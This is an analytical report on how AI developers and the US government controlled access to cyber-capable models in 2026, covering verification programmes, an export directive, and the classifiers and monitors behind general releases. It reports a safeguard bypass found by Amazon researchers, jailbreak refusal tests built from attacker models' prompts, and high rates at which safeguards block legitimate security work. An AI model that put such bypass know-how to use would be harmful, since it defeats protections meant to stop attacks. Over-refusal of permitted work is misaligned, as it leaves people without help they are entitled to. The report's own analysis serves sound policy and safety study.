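OpenAI also forbids members to pass on their access, whether by reselling it, building it into a product or letting customers send requests through it. Without this rule, one approved company could give the public unvetted access.

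### What the developers check and what they take on trust

Both companies require individuals to prove their identity with official documents. Anthropic can also check much of the Red Team evidence against public records, so it asks for links to registries and certificate directories. It warns applicants that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

Anthropic relies on the applicant's word for most of the security controls. For Defense Access, an organisation attests that its staff use a second proof of identity when signing in and that it replaces its API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require a stronger sign-in method that a fake login page can't capture, and will stop allowing long-lived keys. Red Team applicants already attest to the stronger sign-in method, as well as to company accounts, devices the organisation controls, limits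 on outgoing network traffic, and background checks on staff. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and protection against malware.

These controls mainly protect against theft of an approved account. A stolen key that expires within a week is much less useful to a thief than one that lasts for years. The controls do little to stop an applicant who intends to misuse the access from the start, although background checks may identify a dishonest employee.

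Anthropic's software enforces a few of the rules. In Claude Console, where API customers manage their accounts, a workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements. If an organisation exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. However, the console's settings cannot show whether a firm ran background checks.

OpenAI also checks the model of each security key that an individual registers. During registration, the key sends signed information about its model, and OpenAI accepts only models that meet its standard. It names two that it currently rejects.

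Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI checks for each test whether the system's owner has agreed to it, although this is the most important fact in judging misuse. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that they get permission in advance, while OpenAI relies on legal attestations and a policy against unauthorised use. A redacted report shows that a firm has done at least one real job, but not that its next one is authorised. Reading the contract for every test would be impractical, so both developers have to rely on monitoring after admission. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data for this reason.

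Identity checks discourage people who won't attach their real name to what they do, and make it harder for someone to come back after a ban. They are much less effective against someone using a stolen identity, or someone with a clean record and bad intentions.

OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and told their owners to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, so an honest applicant who fails has little information about why.

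### Two applicants: a small firm and a solo bug hunter

Suppose a penetration-testing firm has five staff and has been in business for two years. It has no accreditation and no CVE credit, but two of its testers hold recognised certificates. Suppose also a bug hunter who works alone, looking for flaws in companies' products to collect the rewards (bug bounties) they offer.

At Anthropic, a five-person security testing firm applies for Red Team Access under the rules for smaller firms. It has a registration, a website describing its services, certificates for two testers and a redacted report for a recent client. It must also attest to controls, such as limits on outgoing traffic, that are routine at a bank but may be new to a company this small. If approved, it gets Defense Access in about two days and Red Team Access in two weeks or more. If it had only one certified tester, it would not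 qualify under these rules, but a single CVE credit in its name would meet the test for established firms. This is odd, because finding and reporting one flaw is decent evidence of skill but weak evidence that a firm looks after its access properly.

Even then, the firm can use its new access only on its own systems, which is of little use to a company that tests other people's. To work for clients, it needs a separate approval for what Anthropic calls a managed service, which Anthropic aims to process in about a week. The firm can apply once it holds any tier, so some of the waiting may overlap. Its staff can then run the model for clients, who receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. The firm couldn't offer a product in which clients type their own requests, because Anthropic doesn't yet take applications for those. Anthropic would almost certainly refuse it Specialized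 Access too, unless it had authority to test something like an interbank payment system.

A bug hunter applies to Anthropic for Defense Access as an individual, shows a passport and can expect an answer in about two days. Independent bounty work counts as internal use, so it needs no second approval. The hunter can use Mythos to analyse malware and to check whether a suspected flaw is real, although Mythos costs extra on a Pro plan. Writing exploits and running penetration tests require Red Team Access, which isn't open to individuals. This restriction is awkward for bounty hunters, who usually prove that a flaw is real by exploiting it.

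At OpenAI, the firm's administrator applies for Blue and then for Red. OpenAI publishes no list of evidence comparable to Anthropic's, so the firm can't judge its chances in advance. With Red approval, the firm gets GPT-5.6-Cyber and fewer refusals on Astra. OpenAI allows work on systems that the firm has explicit permission to test, which seems to cover a client's network. But it bars Daybreak from "customer-facing workflows" and sends companies with external services to a separate partner programme, so a firm that sells penetration tests should probably ask OpenAI before relying on a client's permission. In any case, the firm can't give its clients access.

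The bug hunter buys a security key, passes the identity check and gets access to Blue. OpenAI refuses access to Red, every Cyber model and looser safeguards on Astra. In OpenAI's August test, Blue made almost no difference to advanced requests, so the hunter should expect help with checking and analysis but very little with exploit chains. Anthropic gives the hunter its strongest model with some cyber safeguards reduced. This looks like the better offer, but Anthropic has not published a comparable test of Defense Access, so the real difference could be small.

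### The objection that developers now choose winners

The firm in this example can get access, but it has to ask two AI companies for permission to use tools that may become standard in its trade. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, published the week Fable 5 came out, described this as a new centre of power. Security companies used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also compete on access to models. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Axios also pointed out that selective access suits the developers commercially, because they can sell dangerous capabilities while keeping them from criminals.

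Some vendors present admission as an advantage. ArmorCode, which helps businesses manage software flaws, said in August that verified access through Anthropic's programme gave its customers a more accurate picture of their risks, as SecurityBrief US reported. This marketing claim doesn't show that the product improved, but a competitor without access would have reason to worry.

The developers also sell their own security products. Anthropic's Claude Security runs on Mythos. An outside company that wants to build a product through the verification programme can so far apply only at the Defense level, and only if its customers cannot direct the model. There is a fair safety reason for that limit, but it means that security vendors need permission from a competitor.

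The first group given access to Mythos is the best evidence that private selection can miss important defenders. Axios reported in April that the group did not include the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect critical infrastructure in the United States, although the National Security Agency was already using the model. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* repeated the report about CISA and added that there was no full public list of members. Outsiders could not tell whether CISA was absent because of a judgement about risk, a political dispute or an oversight. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that OpenAI was not yet offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to US agencies.

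In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten programmes that give researchers AI models or computing power, including Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Nine stated who was eligible, but six did not state how long access lasted and seven reported nothing about use or results. Lavinda expected to find many hidden requirements but found only three. The paper also follows one award to Lavinda's own research team at a US university, which required staff to get approval even for free AI tools. After 18 days, a request for approval had produced only an automatic ticket.

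This is one case, and the delay was on the university's side, so it is weak evidence of whether developers favour companies over academics. Most of the ten programmes offered credits or ordinary accounts, and none was a cybersecurity programme. The published rules of the Cyber Verification Program are more direct evidence of a gap for academics. A university can apply as an organisation, but Anthropic lists evidence for Red Team applicants only if they are in-house red teams, testing firms or government teams. An academic group that studies how to write exploits doesn't fit any of these types well.

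### Open applications, published criteria and free credits

OpenAI responded to the charge of favouritism with open enrolment. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters in April that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Willison objected that people who wanted the most permissive tools still had to fill in an extra form and wait for OpenAI's decision, which didn't feel much different to him from Project Glasswing. An open form lets unknown researchers apply without lobbying anyone, but OpenAI still decides who gets access, and it has since closed Red to new individual applicants.

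Anthropic's published criteria answer the objection more substantially. A small firm can read what it needs, get any missing certificate and reapply a week after a refusal. This considerably weakens the objection for anyone who can meet the criteria, although these came late. There was no open application for direct use of Mythos in security work from 7 April to 6 October, and organisations admitted early had those six months to learn how to use it.

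Both developers also give away usage. In August Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for groups that secure open-source software. In October it launched free regular scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to operators of critical infrastructure (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI offered $10 million in credits in February, and its *Daybreak* now advertises $1 billion. Credits help defenders who could not otherwise afford the models, and free scans reach volunteers who would never complete a Red Team application. But the developers also decide who gets the credits, and credits for a restricted tier don't help an organisation that fails vetting because of its location or customers.

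### Five questions for a fair programme

In a paper published by Aspen Digital, four Comcast employees argue that no developer should settle these matters alone. Comcast runs communications networks and would be a natural candidate for early access, so they have an interest in the outcome. They base their proposal on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the shared practice in which researchers report a flaw privately and give the maker time to fix it. Before this practice existed, researchers published flaws without warning and companies treated the researchers as attackers. The employees propose five questions that a public framework for access should answer.

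On the first question, who is eligible, Anthropic is now fairly clear for most applicants and OpenAI is much vaguer. The paper proposes basing eligibility on how much harm an organisation's disruption would cause, or on how well placed it is to find important flaws. Anthropic's lower tiers, however, depend more on whether the applicant is a real security professional whose work requires access. This criterion is easier to check and fairer to small firms, but it does nothing to ensure that the most important defenders get in.

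Participants should also know what the developer expects of them. Both companies set detailed rules on security and authorised use. The paper proposes also requiring participants to share lessons with other defenders. Anthropic asked Glasswing's partners to share information as far as they could, but the help pages for its current programme and for Daybreak do not include this requirement.

Both developers have expanded organisations' access in stages, as the paper recommends. But they chose the early groups privately, and a public plan might have exposed gaps such as CISA's reported absence.

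On its fourth question, who brings the parties together, the paper suggests existing bodies such as the US councils that coordinate each critical infrastructure sector. No such body runs either programme, and the developers still decide which applicants to admit. Anthropic wrote in April that an independent organisation might eventually be the best home for large security projects of this kind.

The developers define both the rules and the penalties for breaking them. Anthropic names one offence as grounds for removal: serving customers without approval. Otherwise, it reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The paper recommends setting out consequences in advance but does not propose an independent appeal, which would probably matter more to a firm that has lost access by mistake. Neither company's help pages offer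 one, and a rejected applicant's main option is to reapply to the same company.

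## The government's part in deciding who gets access

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI still decided for themselves who could use their strongest models. By the end of June, the US government had announced a voluntary scheme for seeing such models before release, ordered Anthropic to deny all foreigners access to two of them, and asked OpenAI to hold another back from the public.

A customer who loses access to a model needs to know who made the decision. If the developer chose to restrict the model, the customer can only take the matter up with the developer. If the government issued a legal order, the customer can challenge the order in court. Developers also restrict models at the government's request, and then neither route works well, because the developer can say the government asked for the restriction and the government can say the developer agreed to it.

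### The executive order of 2 June

The voluntary scheme comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Trump had pulled an earlier draft in May, hours before the signing ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China. According to Just Security, neither version made review mandatory, but the final order cut the government's time with a model from 90 days to 30.

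The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a process with these parts:

1. Security agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets that definition.
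3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to select the trusted partners, who get the model early.

The order's text places the 30 days before release to the trusted partners, though the law firm King & Spalding describes them as coming before public release. The partners may get a model weeks before the public does, so the public could wait considerably longer than 30 days.

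The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. A developer that picks its own partners could easily overlook these organisations, so the government's involvement could widen access as well as narrow it.

Two clauses limit the order's legal force. One states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The other states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company left off the partner list cannot sue under it.

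The administration may have had little choice about making the scheme voluntary. Ball and Frazier (2026) had argued in May, in *Kicking the Tires*, that the administration lacked the authority to mandate vetting of frontier models. Another Just Security article made a similar point about the signed order, predicting that courts would immediately block a permit system with no plausible basis in statute. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export law instead.

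### The export-control directive of 12 June

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government told it by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. This included foreign nationals inside the United States, even Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models remained available.

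According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. With their method, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work and that weaker public models could do the same. CyberScoop took much the same view of the reports the administration had relied on, and said it was unclear why officials had set the limit where they did. On this evidence, the Amazon report was a weak reason to withdraw a model. Officials may have had other reasons, but they did not publish the letter or their evidence.

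The legal basis was also unusual. Export controls govern goods, software and technology sent abroad, and they can count sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

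Mayer Brown found both grounds a poor fit. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and a customer who sends requests to Fable receives neither. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many people thought the department did not yet have that power. The rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the directive covered all foreigners. Mayer Brown accepted, however, that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

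The department could in principle have listed the models as controlled items. The Harvard Law Review considered this unlikely, because the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the department had rescinded in May 2025.

### How the two models came back

The department relaxed the directive in two steps. On 26 June it exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable remained unavailable, so for the next few days a few organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards while nobody could use the version built for the public. That makes some sense if officials trusted a short list of users more than they trusted Fable's filters.

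The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought so of the old safeguards too, the case for the directive looks even weaker, but this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion.

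Anthropic also promised designated government agencies expanded early access to major new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and a large amount of computing power for testing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. It is not public whether these commitments were a condition of lifting the controls. Anthropic said some of them covered work it was already doing.

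The government still had influence over Mythos after the legal order. In the same announcement, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials on extending access to Project Glasswing's remaining domestic and foreign members.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June but launched a limited preview instead. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states that OpenAI limited the preview to a few trusted partners and that the government knew who they were. The restriction covered the whole GPT-5.6 family, including Luna, the cheapest version. OpenAI rated even the strongest version, Sol, below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

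OpenAI's wording does not make clear who chose the partners. Quartz (2026) described the result as a government-curated access list and said it went beyond the voluntary review in the June order. CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

OpenAI cooperated but objected to making this kind of process the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. It called the preview a short-term step and the strongest path to wider availability within weeks. Cooperating was probably sensible, because the preview lasted less than two weeks and OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two models completely.

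### A secret framework and a secret list

The agencies finished the framework around 1 August, and the White House decided not to publish it. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that only participating companies would get the details. Staff went over it in meetings with industry, and companies that were not invited did not learn what was in it. Stan reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that open-source developers had largely missed the preview and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the text published. A company that has read the rules can plan a launch around them, which gives it an advantage over a smaller rival that has not.

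Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued on 1 September for records of the framework, the names of its participants and the legal authority behind it. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office, said it would withhold all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index sent with the reply. One record is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record on legal authority.

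The other 28 are messages to AI developers, nearly all of them emails, identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government refused to release them partly because it had drawn the partners from confidential customer lists sent to the cyber director's office. The index does not give the criteria for clearing a partner, but developers apparently submit customers' names and the government clears some of them. An organisation that is not already a customer therefore probably has little chance of being cleared. This procedure also supports Quartz's description of a government-curated list.

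The messages run from 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview, to 17 September, so the government was still clearing partners two months after GPT-5.6 went on general sale. GPT-6 Astra also launched between those dates, and OpenAI mostly declined to name its early testers, but the index does not identify the models or companies involved.

In early November the framework was still secret, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons for withholding it.

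### What an excluded customer can do

| Restriction (2026) | Who decided | Main remedy for an excluded customer |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from 7 April | Anthropic | Ask Anthropic |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn, 12 June | Commerce Department, by legal order | Sue the government |
| Mythos 5 for selected US organisations, 26 June | Commerce Department, by exemption from the order | Sue the government |
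| GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June | OpenAI, at the government's request | Ask OpenAI; no clear claim against the government |
| Mythos 5 for other Glasswing members, after 30 June | Anthropic, in coordination with the government | Ask Anthropic; no clear claim against the government |
| Specialized Access, from 6 October | Anthropic, which reviews applications with the government | Reapply to Anthropic |

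On 23 June one customer, Legion LegalTech, sued in a federal court in Washington to have the June directive set aside. The American litigation software company had built its platform on Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes its claim to a "contractual right and license" to use the model. Legion also argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export statute.

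Legion did not blame Anthropic, which it believed had only obeyed a command. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* takes its title from an independent reviewer cited in the complaint, who thought the government's action was disproportionate. Legion had a direct connection to the directive through its Canadian staff. A customer with only American staff would probably have had a harder case, because the directive did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans.

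The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. This restored Legion's access to the model but removed most of the reason for a court to intervene, so even a strong legal claim may do little for a customer when the restriction is short. Legion's founder, Arthur Rothrock, later supported the suit seeking publication of the framework in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026).

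Customers left out of the GPT-5.6 preview had even less recourse. They had no published order to challenge and no list of criteria to meet, and the executive order gave them no rights.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Critics from different political camps have described the result as a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that a supposedly voluntary order had created an involuntary preapproval regime, citing the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that no single step creates a licensing regime, but together the steps let the administration set the standards, choose who gets a model early and decide when the public may have it. On this account, the directive against Anthropic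 serves as an implicit threat to any developer considering declining a request.

Conner repeated the charge in October in an article for the legal publication Lawfare. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters in practice because Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

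The administration says that the scheme is voluntary and that the June directive responded to a security risk. Some critics accept part of this. A Lawfare article on the directive grants that export controls could be justified for a model with strong hacking abilities if its guardrails failed. Conner concedes that another administration might have acted similarly, but distrusts this one because of its secrecy and its long dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* presents the harsher view that the directive was mainly a way to hurt Anthropic and amounted to an "arbitrary, post-hoc" form of licensing.

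"Licensing" describes June and July fairly well, since two leading developers could not sell their newest models to the public until officials were satisfied. The term fits less well in that a company with a licence normally knows what it had to do to get it. Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards before launch and still had to withdraw the model three days after releasing it. It is impossible to judge whether the framework has made decisions more predictable since August, because its text is secret.

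Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic also supported a power to block unsafe releases, if a statute set out a transparent and fair process. Such a law would give excluded customers a published decision to contest, which those left out of the GPT-5.6 preview did not have.

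## General release under a developer's own usage policy

Most people who use frontier models get access by opening an account and accepting the developer's usage policy, without applying to a trusted-access programme. The developer relies on self-enforcement, so the same company writes the rules, looks for breaches, judges them and decides how much to publish about the results. Anyone can read the rules, but it is much harder to find out whether the developer catches people who break them, because most of the evidence comes from the developer.

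### Rules, safeguards and sanctions

A usage policy has little effect unless the developer backs it with a safeguard that blocks prohibited requests or a sanction that penalises the user afterwards. In July 2026 the British AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to Forkast, they found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks. Moonshot could still ban abusive customers from its own servers, but not people who downloaded the weights.

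OpenAI uses rules, safeguards and sanctions together for its general models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model it released in September, describes what happens when an ordinary customer asks for something dangerous:

1. The usage policy prohibits malicious activity in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. OpenAI may also act against dual-use work if an account shows signs of malicious intent or keeps pushing towards something harmful, for instance by trying again and again to chain exploits.
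2. Astra may refuse because of its training.
3. A fast classifier checks whether the conversation concerns one of these fields. For higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause the text before the user sees it.
4. A slower model, trained to reason about safety, examines anything the classifiers flag. It sorts the answer by type of threat and blocks it if the risk is high.
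5. If an account collects enough flags, OpenAI may review it, usually by software and sometimes by hand. It can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, remove advanced cyber or biology functions, or suspend or ban the account.

The classifiers block some work that the written policy permits. For example, customers without approval cannot get help with large-scale vulnerability research or troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus. The usage policy alone therefore gives honest customers a poor idea of what the model will do.

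If a company's product runs on the API, banning the company over one abusive user could cut off thousands of innocent people. Such companies can include an identifier for each end user in their requests, which lets OpenAI act against that user alone. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" for dual-use work and admits that some valuable defensive work may trigger it.

The thresholds for sanctions vary between products, and OpenAI expects to keep changing them. Its description of account enforcement omits the number of accounts restricted, how often those restrictions were wrong, and any appeal process. This is the weakest part of OpenAI's self-enforcement, because customers have almost no evidence for judging whether the sanctions are fair, whereas the safeguards come with test results.

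### How the general models differ

Anthropic polices its general models in broadly the same way as OpenAI, but relies more on sending flagged requests to a weaker model. For its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot relies much more on what it left out of training.

| General model | Main limits on help with hacking | Hacking results the developer published | How to get fewer limits |
|---|---|---|---|
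| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Refusals, classifiers, account sanctions | Exploit tests with safeguards loosened | Apply to Daybreak |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | Classifiers and other safeguards | Scores for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards | Apply for Mythos 5.2 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Less security material in training | Exploit tests with and without that material | Download the weights and retrain them |

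Google seems to have moved towards the same arrangement as OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an article on the September launch by the analyst firm Futurum Group, lists Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash among the models whose most cyber-capable configuration requires a separate tier of access. If that is right, all three companies release models generally for ordinary work and restrict hacking to vetted users.

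A vetted tier makes strict filtering easier to defend, because a developer that blocks a penetration tester can at least tell the tester where to apply for access. It also reduces the commercial pressure to loosen the general model's filters, since the customers with the strongest reason to complain can apply for vetted access instead.

### A test of refusals

Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the cybersecurity test, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. To generate the requests, OpenAI instructed attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, to find prompts that would jailbreak earlier GPT models, and collected the results into a fixed set. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had not helped produce Astra's training data. If they had all come from attackers used in training, Astra might have scored well simply because it had been trained on similar prompts.

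OpenAI ran the same kind of test for biology, and later added two cheaper models of the same generation:

| Share of jailbreak prompts refused | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe risk | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |

The improvement in cybersecurity is too large to be chance. OpenAI's 95% confidence intervals run from 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and from 53.9% to 64.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the test favours the newer model, because the attackers designed the prompts to defeat older ones. OpenAI expected the older models to do badly and warns that their scores do not represent their behaviour in ordinary use. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 94% of the high-risk biology requests in the test, which is fairly obviously not its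 normal rate.

The test also leaves out the classifiers, the reasoning model and the account sanctions. Any of these can still stop an attempt that gets past Astra's training, so a real customer would succeed less often than the 8.5% measured in the test.

Real attackers try more than one prompt. If each disguised request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. The attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one trick will probably resist close copies of it, but an attacker can also learn from each refusal. In a separate OpenAI test, attackers adapt over several turns and the model passes only if it resists every attempt. Astra also did better than earlier models on that test.

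A refusal test cannot detect users who never ask for anything forbidden. OpenAI's own threat analysis includes users who combine permitted steps, spread over several sessions or accounts, into a harmful operation. The percentage also does not measure how useful the model's answers were to an attacker. A vague outline of an attack counts as a failure to refuse even if an attacker could do nothing with it.

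OpenAI's tests of the whole system are more informative about what an outsider would face. Previously reported jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits on ExploitBench. OpenAI's searches for new jailbreaks found some that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private testing firms, which could see at which stage a request had failed, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. One part of the automated search took about 200,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors. This is a serious effort, but the new jailbreaks OpenAI found suggest that outsiders will find more.

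These results all describe Astra as it was in September. OpenAI released a successor in November, with its own *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), so the 91.5% figure was not measured on the model customers now use.

### Legitimate work that the safeguards stop

A model could score 100% on a refusal test by refusing everything, so refusal rates mean little without knowing how often the model also refuses harmless requests. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio measured both for Astra with a set of safeguards switched on. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%.

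About half as many dangerous requests got through as before, but the share of harmless requests that Astra blocked rose from 1% to 4.7%. That trade-off seems reasonable for requests about biological weapons, where a single success could be catastrophic, though a biologist who asks the model fifty questions a day would probably notice the difference. SecureBio had also cautioned, when testing GPT-5.6 Sol, that the answers a model does give vary widely in risk.

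Safeguards hinder legitimate work far more in cybersecurity. OpenAI measured how often its models completed defensive tasks with ordinary safeguards and with Daybreak Blue, the lower tier for approved defenders. A proof-of-concept exploit demonstrates that a flaw can do damage.

| Task | Astra, ordinary | Astra, Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
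| Proof-of-concept exploits | 2.4% | 92% | 5% | 90% |
| Red-team work | 7.4% | 76.9% | 8% | 66% |

Astra can evidently do most of this work, but OpenAI blocks nearly all of it in the general release. These blocks differ from SecureBio's 4.7% because the system has correctly identified a request for an exploit, and OpenAI has decided that unapproved customers should not have one. A more accurate classifier could reduce the mistakes in biology but would do little for an unapproved penetration tester.

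The results also show that Daybreak Blue is more useful than OpenAI's August test of advanced requests suggested. Astra with Blue completes only 3.5% of those requests, but Blue makes a very large difference in the more common job of proving that one flaw is real. Most Blue users still can't use it with Astra.

OpenAI warned when it announced Astra's safeguards that they might also slow, pause or stop tasks that did not appear related to hacking, especially during long agent runs. One cause is a monitor for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions. ChatGPT and Codex users may be able to review a paused action and let the work continue, but a task on the API stops. Companies that leave agents running overnight through the API are therefore the most exposed to false alarms.

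Astra is stricter still with accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk, refusing them most of the dual-use help that other customers get. This is a clever way to deal with a suspicious account without banning it, but OpenAI has not published how often it flags honest customers. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wants in the long term, and it plans to loosen them.

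### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so it could not rely on classifiers or bans. The company released the model through its apps and API on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. For those 12 days it could in principle have enforced rules on every user. The model's download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and the company's own licence. The model is about seven times the size of the Llama model that needed $200,000 worth of chips, so few people can run it at home, but any company that hosts models can offer it.

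Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes a much larger amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, across hundreds of kinds of work. The model got better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as this training increased. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced this improvement to two sources. One was some security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between the initial training on huge amounts of text and the final practice on tasks. The other was the security tasks included in reinforcement learning.

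Moonshot removed security-related data at both stages and kept the general coding tasks. To measure the effect, it gave several models recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers. Each test went as follows:

1. The model received the program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint.
2. It had to make the program run code of the model's choosing, with the usual protections against this switched on.
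3. It passed if it succeeded within three attempts.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives Moonshot's scores for its own models and for a rival open model from DeepSeek:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

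Removing the data doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% of tasks to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Most of the ability to write exploits must have come from elsewhere, probably from getting better at programming in general, because writing an exploit requires much the same skill as finding an obscure bug. A developer could perhaps remove more of this ability by making the model worse at programming, but no company wants to sell such a model. K3.1 Pro remained very good at ordinary programming, scoring 65.7% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

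Maier rightly values the comparison, because developers rarely publish results for the same model with and without a safety measure. Maier also points out that Moonshot ran the test internally, and that 81% is a high score for a model anyone can download.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid extending the frontier of hacking ability with open weights, and did not claim to have made the model harmless. It said K3.1 Pro was still behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. By Moonshot's own numbers, the removal mattered for this aim, because without it K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's open model on the exploit test instead of coming second. Moonshot also argued that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

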